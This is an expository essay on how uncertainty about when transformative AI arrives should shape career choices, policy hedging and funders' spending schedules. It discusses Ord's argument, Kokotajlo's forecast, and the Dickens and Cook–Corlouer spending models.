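The start of 2029 is the worst date for the drop if the student chooses the degree. The job is still the better choice for almost any date before late 2034, so Levin's answer is fairly robust for this student, though the size of the job's advantage depends more on the date.

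Leverage probably declines gradually. If it falls in a straight line from 3 at the start of 2027 to 1 at the end of 2036, the job is worth 125 and the degree 116, a lead of only 8%. A degree that made the student 60% more effective would then be worth taking, whereas if leverage dropped suddenly at 2029, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to match the job. Some of the drop could be sudden, since a new president might change within a few months how much a policy adviser can achieve. But Levin argues that leverage is higher now mainly because few people are working on the problem and they can better predict who will build AI, and neither is likely to change suddenly.

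Levin doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's degree, and suspects that people in AI safety may already divide their effort roughly in line with the adjusted weights. The example is most useful for showing that a student should question the leverage multiplier first.

### Ord's case for planning across the whole range

Ord's March 2026 Forethought essay gives two reasons for spreading probability over a wide range of dates. First, well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Anyone who was confident would have to think their equally well-informed peers were very unlikely to see things more clearly than they do, when presumably those peers do so about half the time. Second, many well-informed people are themselves very uncertain, including some whom the public associates with a single date.

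His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*. In the forecast that Ord quotes, the most likely single year for AI that matches top human experts at almost all mental tasks was 2028. But Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a one-in-ten chance to dates after about 2050. Ord turned this into presidential terms:

| When AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability |
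|---|---|
| The current term | 28% |
| The next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later terms | 24% |

The next term is the most likely, but someone who planned only for it would have the wrong term almost two times in three.

Experts disagree partly because they use different definitions, and that part of their disagreement is no reason to be unsure about any one event. Ord's argument still holds because he also compares three forecasters, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who answered the same question in 2023. They gave very different medians for the year when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. New evidence can still justify a narrower range. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out seven months after Ord's essay, and anyone who finds it convincing should probably put less weight on distant dates than they did in March, though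 it gives them much less reason to rule those dates out.

Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive doesn't justify governments picking the date they like best. Ord compares doing so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for better evidence doesn't help either, because the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is about to arrive, when only crude responses will be left.

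He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge by giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for it. He thinks professionals who already work on AI risk do this, but worries that some have gone further and are betting on early arrival.

Under logarithmic returns, hedging loses much less expected success than betting heavily on early arrival. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of coming early, success is equally valuable in both cases, and one community does all the work. The early case should then get 20% of the effort. Giving it a third instead reduces expected success only slightly. Giving it 90% causes a loss about thirty times as large, because the later case, which is four times as likely, gets only a tenth of the work. If work on early arrival is twice as valuable for some other reason, such as a greater danger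 of catastrophe, a third is exactly the right share.

Ord returned to the subject in an 80,000 Hours interview that summer, and Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarises fourteen mistakes that Ord often sees. One is that people choose the plan they would regret least instead of the one likely to do the most good. They imagine how foolish they would feel if AI overtook a project after years of work, so they avoid slow projects. Cotton-Barratt feared in 2015 that the prospect of looking silly would keep people from preparing for early arrival, and Ord now sees a similar fear keeping them from preparing for late arrival.

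Ord told Wiblin that the risk of AI coming first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good as the alternative. That is true, but few people have such an option. His example of starting a charity that more than 10,000 people have since joined may be one, but he chose the example knowing that the charity had succeeded.

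### Spending without windows

Funders with savings can avoid windows completely by working out how much to spend each year. The models for doing this predate the 2026 analyses, but they make fuller use of a probability distribution than any of those analyses do.

Michael Dickens built a simple model in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*. In his model, donors choose once a decade how much of their money to spend on safety research, and the rest earns a return. When AGI arrives, everyone dies if the total research falls short of some unknown amount. Otherwise, the donors benefit in proportion to the logarithm of the money they have left, which they can use for other good purposes. Spending early protects against AGI arriving early, while saving allows more research later and leaves more money at the end.

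With a median arrival date around 2050, spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is only ten years away, spending is 5% a year for that decade, then drops to between 1% and 2% if AGI hasn't arrived. It drops even though AGI must by then be closer, because on Dickens's logarithmic bell curve a long wait is evidence that the remaining wait will be long too.

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer included many more details. In its simplest form, the Cook and Corlouer model has three equations:

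M′(t) = rM(t) − x(t)

R′(t) = x(t)^η

U = ∫ p(t) × S(R(t)) dt

Money, M, grows at the rate of return, r, and shrinks by the amount spent, x. Research, R, grows with spending, but the exponent η is less than one, so each extra dollar spent per year adds less than the last. At the preferred value of η, 0.3, doubling yearly spending makes research grow 1.23 times as fast. S is the chance of success, which follows an S-shaped curve, and p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t. The funder seeks the spending schedule that maximizes U, the overall chance of success.

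The arrival distribution enters the model only through p(t), which the user sets by giving two dates and the chance of AGI by each. The full model adds influence over AI developers, which money can buy, the loss of research and influence over time, and a discount for other disasters that might make the work useless. It can also include a warning shortly before AGI arrives, which lets the funder spend quickly.

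Cook and Corlouer calculated the best average spending rates for 2022–2030 as a share of the funder's capital:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

In every row, the funder should spend more slowly if AGI arrives later, but the difference is largest when the problem is hard. If AGI is close, the funder has no time to save and should spend quickly even though success is unlikely, but if it is decades away, the funder can save for the steep part of the S-shaped curve.

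A good spending schedule also helps more when AGI is close. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best schedule for a medium problem improves the chance of success by 39% if the median AGI date is 2030 and by 12% if it is 2050. For a hard problem and a 2050 median, the gain is under 2%.

In the model, a funder occasionally does best to bet on dates it thinks unlikely. Cook's preferred figures assume that influence over AI developers loses half its value in under three years and eventually costs fifty times what it did in 2015. If research is a poor substitute for that influence, a funder whose median arrival date is 2050 may get the most from spending quickly, because it can't buy the same influence later.

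In the comments on the Cook and Corlouer post, one reader was troubled that the heaviest work starts after the single most likely year for AGI in all the results, and asked whether this was absurd enough to discredit the model. It is less strange than it sounds, because the most likely year on a lopsided curve can come well before the median, as it does in Kokotajlo's forecast, so most of the probability may still lie ahead. If the funder's money is growing faster than the yearly chance of AGI is falling, it makes sense for the largest efforts to come later.

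The two models recommend very different spending rates. Dickens recommends spending 5% a year when AGI is about ten years away, while Cook and Corlouer recommend 25–35% for a median eight years away. The rates differ probably mainly because Dickens values whatever money is left after AGI arrives, while Cook and Corlouer count only success. An earlier draft of Dickens's model, which also ignored leftover money, recommended spending a much larger share of the budget each decade, and sometimes all of it. So the value placed on leftover money can affect the schedule more than a twenty-year delay in AGI, which lowers the peak rate only from 5% to about 3% in Dickens's final version.

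### Windows or a full distribution?

A full distribution has no arbitrary cutoff, so a small change in the forecast can't reverse the advice. It also distinguishes between arrival dates that the label "AI-soon" groups together, such as next year and nineteen years from now, which call for very different spending in both models.

The drawback is that this method requires many guesses. Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each of them, "sometimes no more". A smooth curve can make the result look more reliable than the guesses behind it. The post appeared on 24 October 2022 and counted $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community. More than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which collapsed the next month, and no choice of arrival distribution would have protected a funder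 from that mistake.

Distributions are also hard to discuss. Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's forecast to a clever policymaker, who concludes that he has no idea when AI will arrive. Ord considers this a better summary than "four years", which most listeners would take to mean between three and five. But a minister would find it much easier to act on a 28% chance of arrival during the current term than on "no idea". To get that figure, Ord had to group the years into periods.

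Periods also help people divide the work. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord said individuals don't each need to prepare for every date, as long as somebody is preparing for each plausible one. Someone who can achieve something now should do so, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't abandon it because AI might come first. An organisation can have one team for the current presidential term and another for the 2030s, but it can hardly have one for each of the next seventy years.

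A reader of Delaney's post on timelines suggested a table with particular projects as rows and arrival periods as columns, each cell giving a rough estimate of leverage such as "high" or "low". Projects that scored well in every column would be good choices for anyone very uncertain about timelines. The table could also show periods that offer high leverage but that hardly anyone is working on. Filling it in would be far easier than estimating 40 numbers, and people could argue about one cell at a time.

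The table's columns could still leave gaps in preparation if each team took its own column too literally. If one team prepared only for arrival before 2029 and the next started at 2035, nobody would be ready for 2031. Overlapping periods would reduce that danger, as would checking how the score of any project near a boundary would change if AI came two years earlier or later. Putting everyone to work on the most probable column would be more harmful. In Kokotajlo's forecast, that would leave nobody preparing for the other columns, which have a combined probability of 65%.
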